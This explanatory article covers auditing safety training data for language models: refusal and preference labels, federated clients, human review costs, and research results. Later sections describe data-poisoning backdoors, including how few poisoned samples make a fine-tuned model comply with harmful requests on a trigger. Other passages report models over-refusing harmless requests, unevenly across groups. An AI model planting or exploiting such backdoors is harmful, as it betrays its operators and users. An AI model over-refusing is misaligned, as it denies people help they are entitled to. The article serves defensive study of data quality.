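# Auditing safety training data in fine-tuning and federated learning

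## Safety training data, fine-tuning and federated learning

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with risky requests. It uses safety samples, which are training examples meant to teach a model how to respond to such requests. The most familiar kind, though not the only one, is the refusal sample, in which the response declines the request. OpenAI moved away from hard refusals with GPT-5, and the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rewards the model for whatever help it can give without an unsafe output, such as a partial answer or a redirection.

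A model trained on wrong samples learns the wrong behavior. The people who train it often did not write the samples, and in some arrangements they cannot look at them.

### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and LoRA adapters

In supervised fine-tuning each sample pairs an instruction with a response, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, write the loss for one sample, the quantity that training pushes down, as

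loss = −log [ p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

where x is the instruction and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. An invented refusal sample might have as its instruction "Help me read my sister's private messages without her finding out", and as its response "I can't help you get into someone else's messages. If you're worried about her, I can suggest ways to raise it with her." The formula has no term for whether declining was right. Put the same response behind a harmless instruction and the training run will lower the loss just as readily.

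Refusal samples usually make up a small part of the fine-tuning mix. A share of about 5%, or 500 records in a set of 10,000, is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts, according to the summary of earlier work in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026).

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. In an invented example, the prompt is "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" One response reads "Keep bleach away from ammonia and from acids such as vinegar, because the mixtures give off poisonous gas." The other reads "I'm sorry, I can't discuss dangerous chemicals." The label should mark the first response as better, although for a harmful request it would normally mark the refusal as better.

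In the older procedure, human labelers compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, with the loss

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

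Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other response, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a fixed reference copy. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each step makes y₊ more likely and y₋ less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks y₋ above y₊.

This weighting gives a reversed label more influence than a correct one when the model already prefers the right answer. Suppose the model favours the useful answer about cleaners by a margin of 2 on the scale inside the brackets. A correct label then gets a weight of σ(−2), about 0.12. Reversing the label on the same two texts raises the weight to σ(2), about 0.88, so at that point the reversed label affects the update about seven times as strongly.

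Language models now write many of these pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers from the model for each harmful prompt and built a pair whenever the three included both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, with the refusal as the preferred response.

Both kinds of training can change every parameter of the model, which takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a now common method that needs less of both. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. For GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB.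 The added parameters are called a LoRA adapter, and people can store, send or publish them separately from the model. The adapter contains everything the model learned from the fine-tuning samples.

### A round of federated learning

Everything so far assumes that the samples sit in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind, whose owners type passwords and private messages, and they proposed leaving the data where they are. In federated learning a client is a participant that trains on its own data, and the server is the coordinator that combines the results. Ye and colleagues carried the scheme over to chat models, with clients that hold instruction data or preference pairs. One round has four steps:

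1. The server sends the current global model, or just the current adapter, to the clients taking part.
2. Each client trains it for a while on its own samples.
3. Each client sends the result back. The change in parameters since step 1 is the client's update.
4. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The average gives more weight to clients with more samples:

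θ′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · θₖ

where θₖ stands for the parameters that client k returns, nₖ for its number of samples, and n for the total across the clients in that round. The rule has lasted: *FISGuard* (2026) still has the server weight clients by local data size, with only the LoRA matrices travelling back and forth.

A single parameter is enough to follow the arithmetic. Say it stands at 0.10 when the round begins, and three clients return these values:

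| Client | Samples | Weight | Value returned | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The new global value is 0.17. Client A moved the parameter by 0.40, four times as far as B, while C left it unchanged. The 0.17 alone doesn't show how much each client contributed. Under secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual update, the server's operator can't find out. Without this protocol, the operator can see A's large step but not the reason for it. A's samples may be bad, or its users may simply differ from the others. McMahan and colleagues treated such differences as normal, noting that no single user's data will be representative of the whole population. They left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

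Even the sample counts in the second column come from the clients, since the server never sees what they are counting.

### Curating, filtering, verifying and auditing

People use these four words loosely for any check on training data, though the activities answer different questions.

Curating a dataset means choosing its prompts, their proportions, and the standard for a good response. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports adding short harmless requests to its data because its safety samples paired short requests almost only with refusals. Even if each sample were sound, that imbalance would teach the model to treat short requests as suspicious.

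Filtering removes items by an automatic rule. A per-sample filter accepts or rejects each training example separately, so it could not have caught the imbalance just described. A filter is judged by its detection rate, the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of good items it flags. Measuring either rate requires knowing, for at least some items, which are bad.

Verification determines whether a definite statement is true, for instance that a label follows from a written rule. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model records attributes of each prompt and response, such as the topic and whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and eight hand-written rules turn the attributes into a verdict. Anyone can later recompute the preference label from the stored record without calling the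 language model again. One rule returns "justified refusal" whenever the record shows a sensitive topic, a request for practical instructions and a response that declines. If the record shows these only because the language model misread a harmless question, the rule still returns that verdict and the recomputation still succeeds, even though the label is wrong.

An audit asks what is wrong with a dataset or model, and how much of it is wrong. A dataset-level audit looks for patterns across many examples, while a model audit checks the trained model's behaviour or internals without examining the data. Audits usually involve human judgment at some stage. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of test cases on the safety of AI agents, five reviewers checked every item that had passed automated filtering. They changed the basic safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 items but revised 165 of the finer labels,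 such as the source of the risk, because the filters had removed the coarse errors but not the subtle ones. The reviewers were specialists from the team that built the test set, so the result overstates how well hired reviewers would do on training data.

*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of older public datasets. An automated judge flagged items as violations despite their labels, and the team changed a label only when all three human auditors agreed with the judge. They changed about 14% of labels in BeaverTails and in ToxicChat, two widely used datasets. The procedure could not find wrong labels that the judge agreed with.

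### Who can put bad data in, and what each controls

A poisoned sample is a training example that someone deliberately added or altered to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Many bad samples are not poisoned. Five kinds of people can introduce bad samples into the training data.

| Actor | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Careless curator | Choice of sources, labeling instructions, final mix | Every detail of what the sources contain |
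| Paid contractor | Responses or labels in their own batches | The rest of the dataset and the training |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The whole dataset they upload | The provider's training code and checks |
| Honest client with bad data | Its own samples | Other clients' samples; it runs the agreed program |
| Malicious client | Its samples, its local training and the update it sends | The server's averaging rule and other clients' samples |

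A curator can do damage without meaning to. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) treats imperfect curation as a separate threat. Its example is a company that wants a politically balanced news editor but collects articles that lean one way. The paper also covers an outsider who plants material on the web, but that material reaches a model only when a curator gathers it.

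Labeling instructions can cause problems across much of a dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public set of preference pairs whose label marks the *safer* of two responses, which need not be a safe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran an automatic filter over 43,452 of its pairs, and the filter judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The paper also applied the filter to a second public set, HH-RLHF, and kept only pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs across the two sets. These figures depend on one model's judgments, and its errors would shift them. Still, such a high share of unsafe preferred responses suggests a problem with the instruction more than careless labeling.

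Contractors also make mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) attributes wrong labels in public preference data to noise, bias and heavy workloads. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries. After the reversals, models trained on the data beat a supervised baseline 55.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, up from 51.0%, and 60.2% of the time on TL;DR, up from 59.4%. The gain on HH-RLHF suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong, but the gain on TL;DR is too small to be strong evidence.

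A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies the entire dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as black-box access, in which the customer uploads data and observes outputs but never touches the weights. OpenAI opened its self-serve service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by its own later count thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it, which made it hard to read all the uploaded data. OpenAI is now closing the service, and its deprecation schedule ends the creation of new self-serve jobs on January 6, 2027, but any other provider that trains on uploaded files has the same problem.

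The two federated clients are the hardest to tell apart. A clinic's staff might, out of caution, mark every question about medication doses as one to decline. The clinic follows the protocol exactly, but its update teaches the model to refuse patients elsewhere unnecessarily. A malicious client could hold exactly the same samples, so inspecting the data cannot reveal the motive. The motive still matters for what happens next, because the clinic would probably fix its records if someone told it about the problem.

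### Refusals lost and refusals taught

Bad safety data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, or make it refuse harmless ones that it should answer (over-refusal). Li and colleagues count both as drift from the model's original safety policy. They distinguish drift from a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. A backdoor can cause either problem.

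Lyu and Rahmani point out that one misjudged label is enough to push a model toward answering unsafe prompts or refusing harmless ones, and a single model can do both. Averaged over five training runs, a model they trained on 465 preference pairs refused 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Testing only the toxic prompts would have given a fairly good result and missed the refusals of harmless ones. A detector counted refusals by matching typical refusal phrases, so the figures do not show whether the remaining answers were safe or useful.

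A model can lose refusals without being fine-tuned on bad data. Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that purely harmless fine-tuning samples can weaken a model's existing safety training, so even a perfect check of every sample would have found nothing wrong with that dataset.

### The three-part claim

Whether anyone can check safety data well enough is disputed. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) make the pessimistic case in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, writing that "manual inspection is impractical at scale", that determined adversaries may bypass automated filters, and that client data in federated settings are "not directly observable".

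These statements depend on their qualifiers. "At scale" needs a number, because two people can read 500 refusal samples in a few days but not 500,000. They can still estimate some properties of the larger set by reading a sample of it. The second statement is about determined adversaries, who are only one source of bad samples. A filter that they can get past may still catch mistakes by tired contractors and careless curators. "Directly" leaves room for indirect checks. A server may be able to examine updates, or use robust aggregation, which combines them in a way that limits the effect of unusual ones. It can also test the finished model and ask a client's hardware for an attestation, a signed statement about which program ran on it, though this does not guarantee that the samples are good.

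## What makes a refusal sample correct

Whether refusal samples are correct depends on four separate tests:

1. The prompt warrants refusal: under the developer's policy, the model should decline this request.
2. The response really declines. A response that warns the user and then complies fails this test, and so does one that only misunderstands the question.
3. The preferred response is acceptable in itself, and not just better than the other one. This applies only to preference pairs.
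4. The refusals as a set treat groups and topics evenly.

People seem to agree most readily on whether a response declines, though even that takes some care. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) sorts responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. In one partial refusal, the model said it didn't want to spread stereotypes about Canadians, then wrote the requested essay on why they shouldn't hold important jobs in technology. A reviewer who skimmed the opening could take it for a refusal. Two graduate students outside the research team labelled 500 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

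### Unequal refusals and the matched comparison

Reviewers can detect unequal treatment only by comparing many samples. In an invented set of 200 questions about medicines, half are about deaf patients, and the policy allows either general information or a referral to a pharmacist. One prompt is "My mother is deaf. Can she take ibuprofen with her cold medicine?" and the response is "I can't advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." A reviewer who sees only this sample has no reason to reject it. Across the set, however, the responses decline 56 of the 100 questions about deaf patients and 22 of the 100 others.

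Even that gap doesn't prove unequal treatment. Suppose 60 of the questions about deaf patients involve dangerous doses and 40 are routine, while the others split 20 and 80. A writer who declines 90% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the routine ones, whoever the patient is, will produce exactly these totals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

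adjusted refusal rate = Σₜ P(refusal | group, t) · P(t)

Here t is the type of prompt, benign or toxic, and P(t) is its share of the whole set. In the invented example, the adjusted rate for both groups is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.4, or 39%. In the paper's test data the correction was much smaller, at most 1.16 points for the model Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken. The correction also depends on the prompts being sorted correctly by type.

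The auditor can avoid this sorting with a matched comparison, which means writing each question twice and changing only the group named. For example, one version says "My mother is deaf" and the other says "My mother is short-sighted". A finished dataset rarely contains both versions, so the auditor has to get answers to them from whoever wrote the responses, or from a model trained on the data.

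Only the pairs with different outcomes count. For example, of 100 matched questions, 12 might get a refusal only in the deaf version and 2 only in the short-sighted version. If the group made no difference, the refusal in each of these 14 pairs would be equally likely to occur in either version. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴, or about 1.3%.

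The swap must leave the right answer unchanged. Pregnancy and kidney disease affect which painkillers are safe, so a different response for those groups may be medically correct. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to choose the groups. Small changes in wording can also affect the response. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which looked for false refusals across 15 personas, used several paraphrases of its task prompts.

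In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked three models for diagnoses from MRI scans, X-rays and skin images without attaching any image, and varied the description of the patient. A model should refuse such a request, because it could only answer by inventing a finding. Refusal depended on the patient's description in six of the nine combinations of model and image type. The link was strongest for Claude on skin images, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.92. For Gemini it was weak on X-rays, at 0.20, and undetectable on the other two image types. The prompts stated that one image was attached, which may have encouraged invention, so the results are better evidence of uneven refusal than of how often models invent findings in a clinic.

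Khorramrouz and Levy ran a much larger matched comparison, placing 41 groups in each of 800 templates. Every prompt asked for harmful text about the group, so a lower refusal rate was worse. On average, the models refused most often for Mexicans among nationalities, Jews among religions and transgender people among genders. They refused least often for Americans, Canadians and the French, for Taoists, and for men and women. The gender differences were not statistically significant for GPT-4o.

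Whether a model refuses can depend as much on who is asking as on who is named in the prompt. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Gemma-3-12B refused the same prompts at different rates depending on the user's stated race. The comparison included only prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered (706 in total), so the gap across all prompts would be smaller.

Counting refusals won't show whether one group gets worse answers than another. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged answers to paired questions about end-of-life care and found a pooled bias rate of 26%.

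### The audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

The most detailed evidence on all four tests comes from one public dataset. Anthropic published its Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) in 2022. To build the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses, then marked the more harmful of two candidates. They had no definition of harm to work from. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, drew a random 10% of its 42,000 preferred conversations and labelled those 4,200 by hand:

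| Category | Share | What the preferred response did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Gave nonsense, repeated the request, asked for more information or failed to understand |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |

Most of the "unhelpful" responses aren't refusals, because the model was confused and didn't decline the request. The "harmful" responses were preferable only because the alternatives were worse. Some prompts are also unsuitable for a refusal sample. For example, a cluster that the team called "irrelevant" includes a question about what noises dinosaurs made, which no policy would require a model to decline.

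The paper's authors gave each conversation one label. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, kappa was only 0.50, which, given the category sizes, means the two labels agreed on roughly 70% of conversations. The category totals stayed about the same, so the overall split is more reliable than any individual label. The authors may still share a view of harm that other people would reject.

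Other datasets look better, but still not good. BeaverTails labels 45% of its own preferred responses as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues also labelled the small harmlessness portion of a BIG-bench test and found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

To see what a model learns from the data, they trained three older models that had no extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained each model separately on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version without the roughly 4% of training samples whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound risky and 200 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the refusal rate on safe prompts, then on unsafe prompts.

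| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The full dataset did teach the models to refuse unsafe prompts, along with many safe ones. Some of these apparent refusals only expressed confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia generated an apology for not understanding the question, much like the unhelpful responses in its training data. The detector searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count that response as a refusal.

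To test refusals by group, the team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about absurd forms of discrimination, so that only the term varied. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". "Young" and "old" are relatively common in the helpful part of the dataset, whereas "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part, and the team suspected that the models had learned to associate some groups with harm.

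Removing the identity terms lowered refusals for almost every group, which supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. In GPT-2 it also cut refusals of unsafe prompts by 12 points, so part of the effect may be a general drop in refusing. Training on a set with the same number of samples removed at random would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The refusal rates come from small, old models given loaded questions, so they don't predict how a current assistant would treat an ordinary request.

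### Whether "less harmful" is good enough

One defense of the dataset is that its labels, like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, only rank two responses, so a label can be true even when both responses are bad. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that the labels are relative. The direct preference loss also uses only the comparison, so a model can lower the loss while making both responses less likely.

The defence that a preferred response need only be less harmful than its alternative works for the labels, but not for the usual way of training on them. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a standard recipe, which fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses alone before training it on the pairs. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate the preferred response without seeing the worse one. In one pair, a user claiming to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man, and the preferred response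 asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could choose instead. That may well be less harmful than the alternative, which suggested accusing the man of a second killing, but it is still not a response the model should learn to imitate.

So an audit should record separately whether the label is true and whether the preferred response is fit to imitate. If the label is true but the preferred response is harmful, a curator could keep the pair for the comparison stage and leave it out of the first stage. These experiments don't show how much damage harmful preferred responses do, because none of the three training sets left out only those responses.

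### How often annotators disagree

All of this assumes that someone can tell an acceptable response from a harmful one. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people disagree about this. They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, and dropped 19 raters for careless work. The majority vote of the remaining 104 differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30%, and the reverse was true in 4%. A curator who replaced the expert's labels with the crowd's would therefore mostly be changing labels from unsafe to safe.

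*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) later looked for the reasons by fitting a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* was offensive, even when the model responded well. Clearer instructions might fix that. Others marked a response unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of objecting, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert labels count these responses as safe, but the policy doesn't clearly cover them, so the developer has to decide whether deflection counts as declining. Raters also differed in their values, and a majority vote hides that disagreement without resolving it.

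*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and they disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%. The study's design limited how much the traits could explain, but the gap suggests that recruiting a different mix of raters would not remove most of the disagreement. Refusing a borderline prompt is correct or incorrect only relative to a written policy that is specific enough to cover it.

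Disagreement over borderline samples limits what an auditor can claim. If two competent reviewers would differ on 15% of them, an estimated error rate of 5% depends heavily on which reviewer the auditor hired. Hiring more reviewers costs more and makes the average more stable, but the auditor still has no rule for deciding which borderline samples are correct.

### Over-refusal in trained models

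Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal in 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
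| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both, so a model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests to decline harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates across all 21 models was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, but it isn't safe to infer one rate from the other. Two judge models gave similar counts of over-refusals but quite different counts of harmful answers, which fits the higher human agreement on whether a response declines. Most of these models are small and well behind current ones, so the range of results shows how much training choices can matter but doesn't indicate how often today's leading assistants over-refuse.

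Over-refusal rates varied by group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. When a user wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond, replying that it couldn't produce anything discriminatory. One would expect this from a model that had learned to associate a group's name with harm, although Al Hasan and Biswas did not examine the training data.

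### When models write the refusals

The Helpful and Harmless audit describes data from 2022, when people chose between responses from a weak model. WildGuardMix, the safety dataset that supplied Khorramrouz and Levy's templates, is 87% synthetic. Nonsense and failures to understand should be rarer when a more capable model writes the responses. Such a model can easily produce a clear refusal on request, but choosing which prompts to refuse is harder.

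In an early example, *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) combined a public dataset with conversations between users and the AI assistant in a chat app built by their company. They then removed refusals and similar responses, which made up about a third of the data. They wrote that the prompts behind these responses were often "not necessarily inappropriate", but gave no count. They reported no safety tests, and although their model then did better on reasoning tests, this doesn't show that the refusals were wrong.

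Models also disagree about what is safe. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of them. For *PluriHarms*, a model wrote prompts at specified levels of harm, and those levels correlated with human ratings at 0.59. The model could roughly rank prompts by risk, but a cut-off based on its ranking would misclassify many borderline prompts.

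A single model's mistakes tend to repeat. If three people each mislabel 10% of samples independently, their majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If one model always misjudges the same 10% of samples, the majority vote of three runs is still wrong on 10%. Errors that affect particular groups also repeat. A model that declines too many questions about deaf patients does so in every batch it writes, while a contractor with the same habit affects only one batch.

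A model is much easier to test than a team of contractors. Before using a model to write training samples, a curator can give it thousands of prompts that differ only in the group they name and check whether its refusals change. Contractors would soon notice the repetition, and their answers would stop being independent. The test covers only the groups and topics the curator includes, and someone still has to decide which refusals were right.

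## How much human review can find

A reviewer with a clear written policy can judge most refusal samples one at a time. The claim that "manual inspection is impractical at scale" is about volume, and as an argument it has four premises:

1. Reviewers have to read the whole dataset.
2. Reading it takes too long.
3. A few bad samples are enough to do harm, so reviewers can't afford to miss many.
4. Reviewers recognise a bad sample when they read one.

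Under the last premise, volume is the only obstacle to human review, which is optimistic. If reviewers don't recognise bad samples, they will miss them even in a small dataset.

### Checking a random sample

Nobody has to read the whole dataset to learn that something is wrong with it. Let p be the share of bad samples, and let a reviewer read n samples chosen at random. Each reading has a chance of 1 − p of turning up a good sample, and the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. So

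P(at least one bad sample) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one bad sample, a reviewer has to read ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen samples, where p is the fraction of the set that is bad. This is close to 3/p when p is small. With 250 bad samples in a set of 100,000, p is 0.0025 and the reviewer has to read about 1,200 samples. With the same 250 in a set of 1,000,000, the reviewer has to read about 12,000.

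| Bad samples | Dataset | Readings for a 95% chance | The same, if the reviewer recognises half of the bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 59 | 119 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 119 | 239 |
| 250 | 100,000 | about 1,200 | about 2,400 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | about 12,000 | about 24,000 |

A perfect reviewer reads about 1.2% of a dataset to find one of 250 bad samples, whatever the dataset's size. In a large dataset, that is still a lot of reading.

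Random checks work best on ordinary mistakes, which tend to be common. If contractors have mislabelled about 5% of the examples, reading 500 gives an estimate within about 2 percentage points, whether the dataset has 10,000 examples or 10 million. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a sample of 256 to describe the refusals in a public safety dataset. A phrase search showed that most of them opened by declining and then gave a reason. A sample of that size estimates any such share to within about 6 percentage points.

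A review that finds no bad samples may still have missed many. If a reviewer reads 1,200 samples from a set of 100,000 and finds none bad, they can be 95% confident only that the set holds fewer than about 250 bad samples.

### What reviewers miss

So far the reviewer has recognised every bad sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share s of them, the formula becomes

P(at least one bad sample recognised) = 1 − (1 − s·p)ⁿ

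Halving s roughly doubles the number of readings needed, as the last column of the table shows. At s = 0.1, a set of 100,000 samples with 250 bad ones takes about 12,000 readings. At s = 0, no amount of reading helps. This is the case for flaws that appear only across many samples, such as a higher refusal rate for one group. Competent reviewers disagree about borderline samples, so s also depends on whom the curator hires.

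Two reviewers who each catch 70% of bad samples will together catch 91%, but only if their misses are independent.

A curator can measure s by adding samples with known faults to the reviewers' batches. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, s is about 80%, give or take 11 points. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, so it may be far too high for poisoned samples written to look ordinary.

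False alarms also add work. A reviewer who reads 1,200 samples from the set of 100,000 will see 3 bad ones on average. If the reviewer flags all 3 but also wrongly flags 2% of the good samples, that adds about 24 more, and someone has to check all 27 again.

### Finding one bad sample and removing the rest

Finding one bad sample shows that there is a problem, but leaves nearly all the others in place. If reviewers read a random share f of a set with B bad samples and delete those they recognise, the average number left is

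B · (1 − s·f)

A reviewer who recognises every bad sample has to read 80% of the set to cut 250 bad samples to 50. A reviewer who recognises 90% of them has to read 89%. If a reviewer recognises fewer than 80%, reading the whole set still leaves more than 50 on average.

At one minute per sample, 1,200 readings take 20 hours and 80,000 take about 1,330. Reading all 100,000 samples takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. Ten people could finish in a little over four weeks. At an assumed $30 an hour, the reading would cost about $50,000, not including the cost of settling disagreements.

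One minute per sample is also an assumption, but a reasonable one for short samples. The 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) took from the public WildJailbreak dataset averaged 142 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A reviewer could read such a prompt and a brief refusal in well under a minute, leaving time to decide. Samples for models that write out their reasoning are longer. An extra 1,000 words per sample could add four minutes to each review and bring the total for 100,000 samples above 8,000 hours.

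Some organizations have paid for human judgments on this scale. According to *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), BeaverTails has two collections of human-ranked comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with more than 360,000 comparisons. At a minute per comparison, each collection would take more than 6,000 hours. Whether review on this scale is "impractical" therefore depends partly on the budget. But the *CourtGuard* auditors had to correct many of the BeaverTails labels, so all that human work did not make the labels reliable.

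### How few bad samples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the most extensive evidence that a few bad samples are enough to plant a backdoor. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a particular signal appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

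The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Reading documents at random is impractical at this scale. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if a typical document has 1,000 tokens. A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million of them to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. At one minute per document, that would take more than 50,000 hours.

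Pretraining text is not safety data, though, and the fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case at hand. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a signal would make it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula,

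success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples. For the success rate to stay the same as n grows, 0.86^b · ln n must stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so b has to rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), which is about 3.4. A hundredfold increase in the data therefore calls for only three or four more poisoned samples. The researchers warn that a slightly different selection of results could produce another equation, so the formula is best read as a description of the range they tested.

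They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one set of runs, the backdoor switched the model's answers from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Across the rates they tried on sets of 1,000, the number of poisoned samples needed ranged from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned samples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. The team could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

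These counts make the reviewer's task harder than the example with 250 bad samples suggests. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 50 bad samples in a set of 100,000, a reviewer must read about 6,000 samples, which takes 100 hours. A team that spends 1,330 hours cutting 250 bad samples to 50 may still leave enough for a backdoor to work. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a general loss of model quality grows with the poisoned share of the data, so the count does not determine every kind of damage.

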